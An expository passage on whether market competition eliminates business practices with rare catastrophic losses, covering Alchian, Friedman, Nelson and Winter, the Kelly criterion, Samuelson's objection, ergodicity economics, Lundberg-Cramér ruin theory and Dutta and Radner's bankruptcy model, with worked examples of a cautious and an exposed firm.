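# Long-run survival and short-run profit when business practices carry rare catastrophic losses

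## The selection argument and its terms

Market selection is the process by which competition changes the mix of firms in an economy. Profitable firms stay open, expand and attract imitators, while firms that lose money shrink and eventually close. Economists have used the idea since the mid-twentieth century to explain why businesses in competitive industries often look efficient, even though the people who run them may only roughly understand what makes them work. In its strong form, the claim is that competition leaves only firms that behave about as well as a fully informed profit-seeker would.

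The claim that competition removes bad practices is easy to believe when a practice costs money every month. A *practice* here is a repeated way of doing business that a firm can keep, drop or copy from another firm. A bakery that wastes a tenth of its flour, for example, has higher costs every month than the bakery across the road. But a lender that holds thin reserves, or a chemical plant that skips its inspection shutdowns, may earn a little more than its rivals in almost every year and then, once in several decades, lose most of what it owns. It is much less obvious that competition removes practices like these, or how long that would take.

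### From realized profit to maximum profit

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian set out to explain market outcomes without assuming that managers can foresee the results of their actions. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article, traces his interest in uncertainty to his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation. Alchian began with a case in which nobody has any foresight. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, though none of the drivers knew. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver changes route.

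In Alchian's selection argument, firms that realize positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, regardless of the reasoning, if any, behind the profit. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so some firms will succeed even in an industry where all of them perform poorly. He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.

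Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to show how long a firm can survive by luck. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years. If the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs are still playing after a thousand years. A business may therefore have lasted a century through luck alone, and there may be nothing to learn from its practices. To draw a lesson from its age, one would need to know how many similar businesses started, and the size, risk and frequency of the bets each of them made.

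In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman drew the much stronger conclusion that economists may treat firms *as if* they maximized their expected returns, whatever managers say about how they set prices. He reasoned that a business whose conduct happens to match rational and informed maximization of returns will prosper and acquire the resources to expand, while one whose conduct does not match it will lose resources and can carry on only if somebody outside keeps supplying more. Friedman left "expected returns" open to several readings, but Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, point to a footnote in which he suggests that the plain probability-weighted average of money receipts may suit firms best. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of the later research, count him among the best-known proponents of the selection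 argument. A 2017 introduction to a journal's special issue, *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, calls the "as if" argument the extreme form of the logic of economic selection.

Friedman needed surviving firms to be close to the best possible, whereas Alchian needed them only to beat their actual competitors. Blume and Easley observe that selection can work only on behaviour that some firm already shows, so competition cannot pick out a profit maximizer if no firm maximizes profit. Stephen Enke tried to close the gap between the two positions in 1951 by arguing that where firms compete actively for long enough, only those that have almost or completely optimized, by skill or by luck, will earn the profits they need to stay in business. That may well be right for wasted flour, but the argument depends on poor practices producing poor results soon enough for competition to act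 on them.

### What persists from one year to the next

Sidney Winter, who worked on the problem from his *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) onward, objected that selection among firms, as in biology, requires inheritance. One year's profit can shape the next year's industry only if whatever produced the profit persists and carries over when the firm opens a new branch or another firm imitates it. Alchian said little about how this happens. If a manager stumbled on a profitable action without knowing why it worked, the firm may not repeat it and other firms cannot learn it. Winter also doubted that selection has much force where competition is weak, since a mediocre firm can then last indefinitely.

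His answer, which he developed with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), was the routine, a settled way of pricing, hiring, producing or investing that a firm repeats without working it out each time. Routines do for firms roughly what genes do for organisms. A firm keeps a routine while the results are good enough. Economists call this satisficing, a term Winter had used in the title of *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971). When results disappoint, the firm searches for a replacement by trying to invent one or copying a competitor's. *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (Nelson and Winter, 2002) summarizes the same view, that skills and routines govern what firms do, and that learning and selection shape the routines.

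A practice with rare catastrophic losses does not fit this account well. Its results are good enough in nearly every year, so nothing prompts the firm to search for an alternative, and the first disappointing result may destroy the firm.

Nelson and Winter also built a model in which Friedman's conclusion does hold. As Blume and Easley describe it, all firms have access to the same technology, prices stay fixed, and each firm grows by reinvesting its own earnings. The most profitable firms then grow fastest and come to dominate, and in the long run the industry looks as if every firm maximized profit. This result depends heavily on fixed prices. Nelson and Winter noted that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may shift with market conditions, and a growing firm changes those conditions. In earlier work from 2002, Blume and Easley let prices respond and found that the process need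 not settle down, and that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. Results like this one support Tjalling Koopmans's 1957 request that economists model the process of selection itself instead of appealing to it from outside.

The whole biological comparison needs caution because, as Nelson has stressed, innovation and selection in an economy are to a considerable degree deliberate, and people often undertake them with fairly strong knowledge. Unlike a species, a board of directors can read a report of another firm's accident and drop the same practice before it does any harm. The argument from blind selection is therefore incomplete.

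### Closure, unequal growth and copying

These writers treat several mechanisms as one, though the mechanisms can favor different practices when losses are rare. Here, *selection* means any change in how common a practice is, and it can happen through three channels.

Alchian's language brings to mind selection through closure, in which firms that make losses disappear along with their practices. When a practice's losses are rare, closure has no effect on it most of the time and then a very large one. The effect also depends on how much a firm can lose and still operate, and on whether outsiders will refinance it.

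A business practice can spread through unequal growth without any firm closing. If firms reinvest what they earn, those with higher returns come to hold a larger share of the industry's capital, and customers and suppliers encounter their way of doing business more often. *Displacement* is a firm's loss of customers, funding or independence to a faster-growing rival. A cautious firm can be displaced even if it stays solvent and never makes a loss.

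Copying can change an industry even if no firm closes or changes size. Alchian gave it a large role. He argued that managers who cannot work out the best action adopt what successful enterprises have in common. His reasons included the number of factors managers must consider and their awareness that what matters is their standing relative to competitors. Imitation also spares them from making decisions of their own that would look inexcusable if wrong. Alchian noted that people who depart from the usual rules are called innovators if they succeed and reckless if they fail.

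But managers copy the success they observe, and a rare loss is by definition absent from most observations. Suppose 1,000 firms use a practice that carries a 2% chance of disaster each year. In a typical year, about 20 of them meet disaster. If all 20 close and 30 other firms, impressed by the profits of the remaining 980, adopt the practice that same year, the number of firms using it rises to 1,010 despite the closures.

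### The cautious firm and the exposed firm

An example with two invented firms shows the difficulty precisely. The numbers do not describe any real industry, and real hazards are less constant and less well known.

The *cautious firm* grows by 5% every year. The *exposed firm* uses a riskier practice. Each year it has a 98% chance of growing by 8% and a 2% chance of losing 90% of its capital.

| | Cautious firm | Exposed firm |
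|---|---|---|
| Growth in an ordinary year | 5% | 8% |
| Chance of a tail loss in a year | none | 2% |
| Share of capital that a tail loss destroys | – | 90% |
| Mean return | 5% | 6.04% |

A *tail loss* is a rare loss large enough to destroy much or all of a firm's capital (the name comes from the thin far end, or tail, of a probability distribution). An *ordinary year* is a year without one, and the *hazard* is the chance per year that one occurs, here 2%, or one year in fifty on average. The *mean return* is the probability-weighted average of one year's returns:

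0.98 × 8% + 0.02 × (−90%) = 7.84% − 1.80% = 6.04%.

If each firm starts with capital of 100, then after an ordinary year the exposed firm has 108 and the cautious firm has 105, and the exposed firm's share of their combined capital rises from 50% to 50.7%. After a year with a tail loss, the exposed firm has 10 and its share drops to 8.7%.

*Ruin* is the point at which a firm's capital falls too low for it to continue. That level differs between businesses. A consultancy might rebuild from a tenth of its capital, but a bank would close long before its capital fell that far. The example does not specify whether a firm with 10 left after a tail loss is ruined.

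Which of the two firms competition favours depends on the measure. The exposed firm grows three percentage points faster in an ordinary year, and its mean return is just over one percentage point higher, but the cautious firm is clearly better at avoiding a tail loss. Alchian had already considered a choice of this kind, between one action with a higher mean and a larger spread of outcomes and another with a lower mean and a smaller spread. He called it nonsensical to ask which of them is the maximum, because each action has a distribution of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. People can prefer one distribution to the other, but neither is simply more profitable.

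His own test, realized profit, does not settle the matter either, because both firms pass it in every ordinary year. A manager who tries the exposed firm's practice for five years has a 90% chance of seeing no tail loss, and will probably conclude that the trial succeeded. The exposed firm also never earns its mean return of 6.04% in any single year, since it either gains 8% or loses 90%.

Friedman's inference has a more serious problem, because it ties survival to expected returns. Here the exposed firm has the higher mean return, but the cautious firm never suffers the loss. Dutta and Radner, who remark that the early debate mostly used models without chance, later proved that in their own model a firm that maximizes expected payouts to its owners is sure to fail in finite time. Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues (2002) make a similar distinction for investors in *Market Selection and Survival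 of Investment Strategies*, writing that the chance of survival matters from an evolutionary point of view, not the level of utility.

Another candidate for what competition rewards is the *long-run growth rate*, the compound rate at which one firm's capital almost surely grows over many years. One calculates it by averaging the logarithms of the yearly growth factors (1.08 and 0.10 for the exposed firm) instead of the returns themselves, and the result can differ considerably from the mean return. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule from betting theory, a gambler maximizes this rate.

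The timing of losses across firms also matters. *Independent losses* hit firms that use the same practice at unrelated times, so an attentive observer sees a few every year and can estimate the risk from them. *Shared losses* hit many such firms at once. An industry can then go decades without such a loss, making the practice appear safe, before losing most of its capital in a single year.

The exposed firm's three extra points in an ordinary year can look like skill. In investment management, apparent skill that is really payment for bearing a hidden tail risk is called *fake alpha*. A firm that harms other people by more than its assets are worth is *judgment-proof*. It cannot pay for all the harm it causes, so other people bear part of the loss, and that part never appears in the firm's own returns.

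In *autonomous AI operation*, a firm lets AI agents take consequential actions without a human approving each one. This practice may have returns of this shape, with cheaper and faster work in ordinary years and a rare severe failure. If so, would competition eliminate the firms that adopt it or the firms that don't?

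## How rare losses lower long-run growth

A firm that loses 90% of its capital needs a gain of 900% to recover. At 8% a year, that takes the exposed firm 30 years, and its tail losses come once in 50 years on average. In the same 30 years, the cautious firm more than quadruples its capital. The mean return of 6.04% doesn't reflect this slow recovery because it adds gains and losses together, so eleven or twelve gains of 8% offset a loss of 90%. But when a firm reinvests its capital, each year's result multiplies what the earlier years left.

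### Averaging the logarithms

Let W₀ be a firm's starting capital and R₁, R₂ and so on its growth factors in successive years (1.08 or 0.10 for the exposed firm). After n years the firm has

Wₙ = W₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and dividing by n turns the sum into an average:

(1/n) × ln(Wₙ/W₀) = (ln R₁ + ln R₂ + … + ln Rₙ)/n.

If the years are independent and the odds stay the same, the law of large numbers applies to the right-hand side. With probability one (mathematicians say *almost surely*), the average settles at the expected value of ln R as n grows. Over a long enough run, the capital therefore compounds at the rate

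g = exp(E[ln R]) − 1,

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. The quantity exp(E[ln R]) is the geometric mean of the growth factors. For the exposed firm,

E[ln R] = 0.98 × ln 1.08 + 0.02 × ln 0.10 = 0.07542 − 0.04605 = 0.02937,

so its long-run growth rate is 2.98% a year, against the cautious firm's 5%.

The exposed firm can have a higher mean return than the cautious firm but a lower growth rate. Suppose each firm starts with 100 and runs for a century. The exposed firm will suffer two tail losses on average. With exactly two, it ends with about 1,890, while the cautious firm ends with 13,150. The exposed firm's mean capital after a century is still higher, at about 35,200, because it has a 13% chance of avoiding any tail loss and ending with about 220,000. That outcome accounts for more than four-fifths of the mean.

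Judging risk by volatility can rank the two firms incorrectly. Analysts often estimate long-run growth as the mean return minus half the variance. For the exposed firm this gives 6.04% − 0.94% = 5.10%, slightly ahead of the cautious firm. The estimate works when yearly returns stay close to their mean, and a 90% loss is far from it.

### How much a tail loss can take

The size of the loss matters a great deal. If L is the share of capital that a tail loss destroys, the two firms grow equally fast when

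0.98 × ln 1.08 + 0.02 × ln(1 − L) = ln 1.05.

This gives ln(1 − L) = −1.33, so 1 − L = 0.264 and L = 73.6%. If the tail loss is less than about 74% of capital, the exposed firm still grows faster in the long run, and its practice is better by either measure.

| Share of capital a tail loss destroys | Mean return | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.84% | 6.35% |
| 73.6% | 6.37% | 5.00% |
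| 90% | 6.04% | 2.98% |
| 99% | 5.86% | −1.65% |
| 100% | 5.84% | −100% (average logarithm: minus infinity) |

The exposed firm's mean return stays above the cautious firm's 5% at every loss size. Increasing the loss from 90% to 99% reduces the exposed firm's mean return by less than a fifth of a percentage point, but reduces its long-run growth by more than four and a half points.

The ranking is just as sensitive to the hazard. With a 90% loss, the exposed firm has the higher mean return if the hazard is below about 3.1% a year, but the higher growth rate only if the hazard is below about 1.2%, or one loss in 84 years. A firm could hardly tell from its own history whether its hazard was above or below 1.2%.

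The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of a total loss, however small, makes the average logarithm minus infinity too. This is correct, since a firm cannot grow back from zero capital, but it means the growth rate cannot distinguish a firm with a one-in-a-million hazard from one that will probably be gone in two years. Many firms are also ruined while they still have some capital, so a growth rate calculated as if a firm could keep trading however much it shrank overstates how well the exposed practice does.

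### The best size for a bet

The exposed firm has so far put all its capital at risk every year. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, asked how much a gambler should risk when the odds are in his favour. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games before other people know them. The wire is noisy, so each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. The gambler can bet at even money, so he either doubles his stake or loses it.

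Betting everything on every tip maximizes his expected capital. It also makes him broke with probability one if he keeps going, because sooner or later a tip is wrong. If he bets a fixed fraction f of his capital instead, the average logarithm of his growth factor is

G(f) = q × ln(1 + f) + p × ln(1 − f).

The slope of this function is q/(1 + f) − p/(1 − f). Setting it to zero gives q(1 − f) = p(1 + f), so f = q − p. The best fraction is the gambler's edge, the difference between his chances of winning and losing.

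*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* works through a bet with a 60% chance of winning, for which the Kelly fraction is 20%. Other fractions do worse:

| Fraction of capital bet | Mean gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.52% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.03% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.24% |
| 100% | 20% | −100% |

A gambler who bets twice the Kelly fraction doubles his mean gain but slowly loses his money. After 100 bets with the typical 60 wins and 40 losses, a starting capital of 100 grows to about 750 at the Kelly fraction of 20%, but shrinks to about 78 at 40%. Growth reaches zero at a fraction of about 39%. When the edge is small, the zero-growth fraction is very close to twice the Kelly fraction. Betting half the Kelly fraction reduces growth by only about a quarter.

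### Who ends up ahead

Kelly claimed that a gambler who uses the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of a gambler who uses any other fraction. He added that he had compared only gamblers who stick to one rule for dividing their money. He had not ruled out that someone who varied his bets with the state of play might do better.

Henry Latané reached the same criterion from portfolio management. *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management* (Latané, 1957) describes a game in which a player must put all his money on one colour of ticket at every toss of a fair coin. For each dollar bet, a red ticket pays 2.50 on heads and nothing on tails, blue pays 2.25 on heads and 0.50 on tails, and green pays 1.75 on heads and 0.75 on tails. Blue has the highest mean payout, and red and green have the same mean, 1.25. But green has the highest geometric mean, about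 1.15, compared with 1.06 for blue and 0 for red. Over 100 tosses, red leaves the player with nothing unless every toss comes up heads, and blue beats green only if at least 62 do, which has a probability of about 1%.

Latané (1959) summarized for other economists the general result that, as the number of years grows, the probability approaches one that the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return will be worth more than any other specified portfolio. Latané assumed that the investor faces the same odds every year and reinvests everything.

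In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman closed most of the gap that Kelly had left by considering rival strategies that can depend on everything that has happened so far. He proved that the ratio of any such rival's fortune to the growth maximizer's almost surely converges to a finite limit, whose expected value is at most one. If the rival never goes broke but its shortfalls in expected logarithmic growth add up to infinity, that limit is almost surely zero. In favourable games, the growth maximizer also reaches a distant target in the shortest expected time, subject to a technical condition on the odds.

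Breiman assumed independent repetitions of the same game, finitely many outcomes and infinitely divisible money. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* later extended such results beyond finitely many outcomes. Breiman also credited Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that favourable games have a critical fraction of one's money to bet. A gambler who always bets less than this fraction almost surely becomes rich without limit, and one who always bets more almost surely loses everything eventually.

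The average logarithm of the growth factor is 0.0488 for the cautious firm and 0.0294 for the exposed firm, so the ratio of the cautious firm's capital to the exposed firm's grows in the long run by about 2% a year. With probability 1, the cautious firm eventually moves ahead for good, but this may take a very long time. The exposed firm still has a 40% chance of being ahead after a century, and about a 2% chance after a thousand years. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes the same point about growth-maximizing strategies in general, noting that the long run "can be quite long" in risky situations, which include many business ventures.

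### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971) that a sensible investor need not maximize long-run growth. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person attaches a subjective value, or utility, to each outcome and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Maximizing long-run growth is the same as maximizing expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Samuelson pointed out that most utility functions are not logarithmic, and that a long horizon does not make them so.

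His counterexample uses utility proportional to x^γ/γ, where x is wealth and γ is any number other than zero. Samuelson showed that for all such investors, the growth-maximizing strategy is wrong at every horizon and never becomes a good approximation. A person with γ = 1 values money in proportion to its amount. If that person owns such a firm and has a horizon of a century, he should prefer the exposed practice, because 35,200 is more than 13,150. He should still prefer it at a horizon of a thousand years, when the firm will almost certainly have fallen behind. A person with γ = −1 is more cautious than someone with logarithmic utility. In the bet with a 60% chance of winning, that person should stake about 10% of his capital and accept slower growth.

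Samuelson accepted in his 1971 abstract that the growth maximizer is "virtually certain" to have the higher final wealth in a long sequence, and he opened his 1979 article, *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, by conceding that such a person will beat him with a probability approaching one. As Ross (1999) describes the stakes, calling every other strategy irrational in effect means calling every utility function except the logarithm irrational.

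Even Ziemba, a committed supporter of growth maximization, accepts that the objection also matters in practice. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016), he calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and illustrates one with a thousand simulated runs of 700 successive bets, each with an edge of 14%. Starting with 1,000, a bettor who used the Kelly fraction finished with a median of about 17,300, but he failed to come out ahead in 13% of the runs and finished the worst one with 18. Someone who cannot afford that outcome has a good reason to bet less. Betting half the Kelly fraction cut the share of runs without a gain to under 5%.

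The main claim about market selection still holds despite this objection. A firm's share of its industry's capital depends on what the firm earned and reinvested, and its owner's attitude to risk affects that share only through the practices the owner chooses. Even if an owner has good reasons to prefer the exposed practice, the firm's share of the two firms' combined capital will almost surely shrink towards zero. Samuelson's argument does suggest that rational owners may keep choosing such practices, so a low long-run growth rate will not by itself stop new firms from adopting them.

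### Ergodicity economics and its critics

The physicist Ole Peters draws a more radical conclusion from the same mathematics. A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over a long time equals its expected value across all possible outcomes. The exposed firm's growth is not ergodic, since the firm's expected return is 6.04% but it compounds over time at 2.98%. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters 2019) argues that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists attend to this difference. Peters proposes that people should, and largely do, judge a gamble by how fast it would make their wealth grow over time. If wealth multiplies, this gives the same answer as logarithmic utility. His earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, concerns a lottery with an infinite expected payout. It argues that the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had found the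 time-average growth rate by accident when he assumed logarithmic utility.

Many economists were not persuaded, particularly by the claim that their theory depends on a hidden assumption of ergodicity. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies that expected utility theory assumes nothing about processes over time and applies equally well to a choice made only once. The paper also gives a counterexample to choosing by growth rate. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Process A multiplies wealth by one-thousandth each round, which leaves less than half a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten each round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance of a loss extreme enough to leave practically nothing and to give B the lower average growth rate. Yet B almost certainly leaves the person with $10 million, and practically everyone would choose it.

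The counterexample is a good argument against using the growth rate as a universal rule for decisions. It is a weaker argument against using the growth rate to forecast relative wealth, because three rounds are far too few. Someone who kept playing B would need about 6,900 rounds before the disastrous loss became more likely than not. The example is an extreme version of the exposed firm.

The two sides have also argued over an experiment. Its subjects started with about $150 and made 312 choices between fifty-fifty gambles, once with gambles that added to or subtracted from their money and once with gambles that multiplied it. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that their choices fitted roughly linear utility when the gambles were additive and roughly logarithmic utility when they were multiplicative, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues,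 responding to an early version, object that the experimenters analysed each choice as if the subjects received its outcome, when the payment depended on ten rounds drawn at random, with limits on the total. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to evaluate, and this alone could have made people more careful. The later published version keeps the main conclusion.

The experiment is evidence about how people choose, though the confusion between difficulty and growth makes it hard to interpret. The outcome of that dispute would not change the two firms' growth rates. Selection among firms that already use different practices depends only on the arithmetic, which both sides accept.

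### When the reasoning applies to a firm

Kelly wrote that his theory might apply to other economic situations, provided that profits can be reinvested and the decision-maker can vary the amount at stake. In his example of a case without reinvestment, a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. The gambler should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected payout, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides it differently.

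Some firms are in the same position as this gambler. Suppose a parent company takes a subsidiary's profits and covers its losses each year, so that the subsidiary always starts with 100. The exposed practice then yields 6.04 a year on average and the cautious practice 5, and over a long period the exposed practice almost surely brings in more. A government that reliably rescues banks has a similar effect. Besides keeping an unprofitable firm alive, such support changes which practice is more profitable. If both firms instead pay out the same fraction of their capital as ordinary dividends every year, both grow more slowly and their ranking stays the same.

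The firm must also face the risk repeatedly, because the long-run growth rate is a poor guide to what will happen to a company that uses a practice for a single three-year contract. The odds must stay roughly the same each time, too. If the risk rises as equipment ages or staff forget why a precaution existed, average growth over past years will overstate future growth.

Finally, a firm that can choose how much to expose may be able to combine the two practices. Suppose it puts a fraction of its capital into the exposed practice each year and runs the rest like the cautious firm. Its growth rate is highest, at about 5.23%, when that fraction is 38%. A tail loss then costs it 31% of its capital. Above roughly two-thirds, it grows more slowly than the cautious firm. Judged by long-run growth, then, the exposed firm's mistake is using the practice on too large a scale, and a competitor that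 uses it on a smaller scale will outgrow both firms. This only works if the damage stays within the part of the business that took the risk. If a chemical company skips inspections at one of its three plants and an accident there leads to claims against the whole company, the capital in the other two plants is exposed too.

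## When a loss ends the firm

Suppose the exposed firm cannot stay open with only a tenth of its capital, so its first tail loss ends it. The long-run growth rate then does not indicate when the firm will fail, so it helps to calculate survival directly.

### Repeated exposure to the same hazard

If a firm has a 2% chance each year of a loss that ends it, its chance of surviving n years is 0.98ⁿ. This is 82% for 10 years, 49% for 35 years and 13% for 100 years. More than half of such firms close within 35 years, but a few last much longer and raise the average lifespan to 50 years.

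Even if failed firms count as zero, the exposed practice turns a starting capital of 100 into a mean of about 29,200 after a century, more than twice the cautious firm's 13,150. An owner who cares only about the mean would therefore still choose the exposed practice.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, point out that each small risk of ruin can look reasonable on its own, but someone who keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined with probability one. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". They apply this rule only to irreversible harm to society as a whole, and leave individuals to decide whether to risk their own ruin.

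The rule would be too strict for a single firm, because ruin that is certain eventually can still be very far off. A firm with a hazard of one in ten thousand a year has a 99% chance of surviving a century. Ruin is also not certain if the hazard falls fast enough. If the hazard starts at 2% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the firm has a 67% chance of never suffering a tail loss. A firm can reduce its hazard over time by building up a reserve.

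### An insurer's reserve

Actuaries have studied reserves of this kind since 1903, when the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg began what is now ruin theory. Harald Cramér later developed his model. In the notation of Gudmundarson, Guerra and de Moura (2021), in *Minimizing Ruin Probability Under Dependencies for Insurance Pricing*, an insurer's reserve at time t is

X(t) = u + ct − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N).

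The insurer starts with a reserve of u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random moments, on average λ a year, and their sizes Y₁, Y₂ and so on are random with mean μ. By time t the insurer has paid N claims. Ruin occurs when the reserve reaches zero.

If premiums do no more than cover average claims, ruin is certain. If the premium rate c is larger than the average claims per unit of time, λμ, the reserve tends to grow and the insurer may survive forever. The danger is greatest at the beginning, when a few claims can use up a small reserve. An insurer that starts with almost nothing has a ruin probability of λμ/c, or 83% if premiums exceed average claims by a fifth.

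A larger initial reserve reduces this probability quickly. Lundberg's bound is

probability of ruin ≤ exp(−Ru),

where R is a positive number that satisfies λ(E[exp(RY)] − 1) = cR. This choice of R keeps the expected value of exp(−R × reserve) constant over time. The quantity starts at exp(−Ru), and it is at least 1 whenever the reserve has run out. The probability of running out therefore cannot exceed exp(−Ru), or the expected value would have risen.

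When claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, the probability of a claim falls quickly with its size. For this case, *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives R = (c − λμ)/(μc), where R is the exponential rate at which the ruin probability falls as the initial reserve grows, c is premium income per unit of time, λ is the expected number of claims in that time, and μ is the average claim size. If premiums exceed expected claims by a fifth, a reserve of ten times the average claim leaves a ruin probability of about 16%. A reserve of twenty times the average claim reduces it to 3%, and one of thirty times to 0.6%.

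The bound fails for heavy-tailed claims, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases. For such claims E[exp(RY)] is infinite for every positive R, so no suitable R exists. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the formula that replaces the bound for a large class of these distributions, called subexponential. For large u,

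probability of ruin ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × ∫ᵤ^∞ P(Y > z) dz.

When two heavy-tailed claims add up to a very large total, almost all of it usually comes from one of them. An insurer with such claims typically fails because of a single claim, while one with light-tailed claims typically fails after a run of bad luck, which its managers may see coming.

Suppose the average claim is still 1, but the chance that a claim exceeds z is 1/(1 + z)². The ruin probability is then roughly 5/(1 + u) for large reserves. Reducing it to about 0.5% requires a reserve of 1,000 average claims, compared with 31 for exponential claims, and doubling that reserve only halves the ruin probability.

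In this model, the size of a claim doesn't depend on the size of the insurer. The exposed firm's loss, however, is a share of its capital, so growth doesn't protect it. A chemical company whose worst accident would cost a fixed sum can eventually save enough to survive it. Making more loans doesn't protect a bank whose worst loss is a share of its loans, because the loss grows with them.

Even an insurer that chooses only its prices faces a conflict between profit and survival. Gudmundarson and colleagues model an insurer that has fixed costs and loses customers when it raises premiums. In every case they consider, the price that minimizes the probability of ruin differs from the price that maximizes expected profit. With a single type of risk, a profitable insurer is safest charging more than the profit-maximizing price and serving fewer customers.

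### Why the profit maximizer runs out of capital

The insurer in Lundberg's model keeps all its profit. Dutta and Radner added payouts to owners. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's yearly earnings are normally distributed with mean m and variance s, and earnings in separate periods are independent. The firm's reserve therefore follows a random walk in continuous time, with an upward drift. Earnings add to the reserve, payouts reduce it, and the firm fails when the reserve reaches zero.

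The result depends on how profit is defined. Dutta and Radner define it as the expected value of all payouts, discounted at an interest rate r. If profit meant earnings instead, the best policy would be to never pay anything out, because that keeps the firm earning for as long as possible. They note that Nelson and Winter use the earnings definition, under which a fully rational profit maximizer would win the selection contest.

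Let V(y) be the value of the firm to its owners when the reserve is y. Paying out one more unit gives the owners 1 now but reduces the firm's future value by about V′(y), the slope of V. Near zero, the slope is well above 1 because an extra unit in reserve may prevent failure, so the firm should pay nothing. Each further unit adds less protection, and the slope falls until it reaches 1 at some level b. Above b, an extra unit is worth more to the owners paid out than kept in reserve. The best policy is therefore a barrier policy, in which the firm pays nothing while its reserve is below b and immediately pays out any excess over b. Martin Shubik and Gerald Thompson had found the same kind of policy in a related model in 1959.

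A barrier makes failure certain. Every time the reserve stands at b, there is some fixed chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it returns to b. The firm repeats this gamble until it loses, just as the exposed firm does with its yearly hazard, and it can never reduce the risk by saving more. Its expected lifetime from a reserve of y is

a(1 − exp(−2my/s)) − y/m, where a = (s/2m²) exp(2mb/s).

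If m = 1 and s = 4, the firm earns 1 a year on average and makes a loss in about 31% of years. Starting from a full reserve, it lasts about 8.8 years on average if b = 4 and 285 years if b = 10. The lifetime is this sensitive to the barrier because of the exponential in the formula.

The interest rate determines which barrier is best. If α and −β are the positive and negative solutions of (s/2)x² + mx − r = 0, then b = 2 ln(β/α)/(α + β). For the same firm this gives:

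| Interest rate | Profit-maximizing barrier | Expected lifetime from a full reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.2 | about 890 years |
| 5% | 8.4 | about 121 years |
| 10% | 5.7 | about 28 years |
| 20% | 3.6 | about 6.5 years |

All four firms maximize profit and are certain to fail, but the first may outlast any industry we know of. "Fails in finite time" therefore puts almost no limit on how long a firm lasts. The theorem matters in practice mainly when owners are impatient or earnings are very uncertain.

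A firm close to its best barrier can also become much safer while losing little value. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm with the best barrier and a full reserve of 8.4 is worth 20 to its owners. If it raises the barrier to 12 without raising new capital, its value falls by 9%, to about 18.2, while its expected lifetime rises from 121 years to nearly 790.

A firm can have a real chance of lasting forever if it lets its reserve grow without limit. Dutta and Radner give the example of a constant payout w that is smaller than average earnings m. Its probability of never failing is

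1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s).

Starting with the same 8.4 and paying out 0.5 a year, the firm has an 88% chance of surviving forever. But its payouts are worth only about 9.4 to the owners, less than half as much as the profit maximizer's.

In the fuller version of the model, managers also choose among ways of doing business with different means and variances. A profit maximizer with almost no reserve picks the one with the highest ratio of mean to variance, as a manager concerned only with survival would. As its reserve grows, the firm accepts more variance, and at the barrier, where the reserve is full, it picks the highest mean regardless of variance. This is relevant to the exposed firm's practice, which has the higher mean return.

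Dutta and Radner's firms fail through accumulated losses, though, never a sudden catastrophe, because their reserves move continuously. The lifetimes in the table would therefore be too long for a firm that could lose 20 in one day. But such a firm is still certain to fail eventually if it never holds more than b and every year brings the same chance of a loss larger than b.

Dutta and Radner also assume that additional capital becomes less and less productive, because otherwise the maximum profit would be either infinite or zero. Their result therefore describes a firm with limited room to expand, whereas the cautious and exposed firms in the growth calculations could reinvest any amount at the same return. Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, gives conditions under which profit maximization still makes bankruptcy certain when the firm can change its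 scale.

### Investors, new firms and two exceptions

An advocate of Friedman's view could reply that firms need investors, who will fund only profit maximizers. Dutta and Radner tested this by adding a capital market in which all investors want the highest expected return, regardless of risk.

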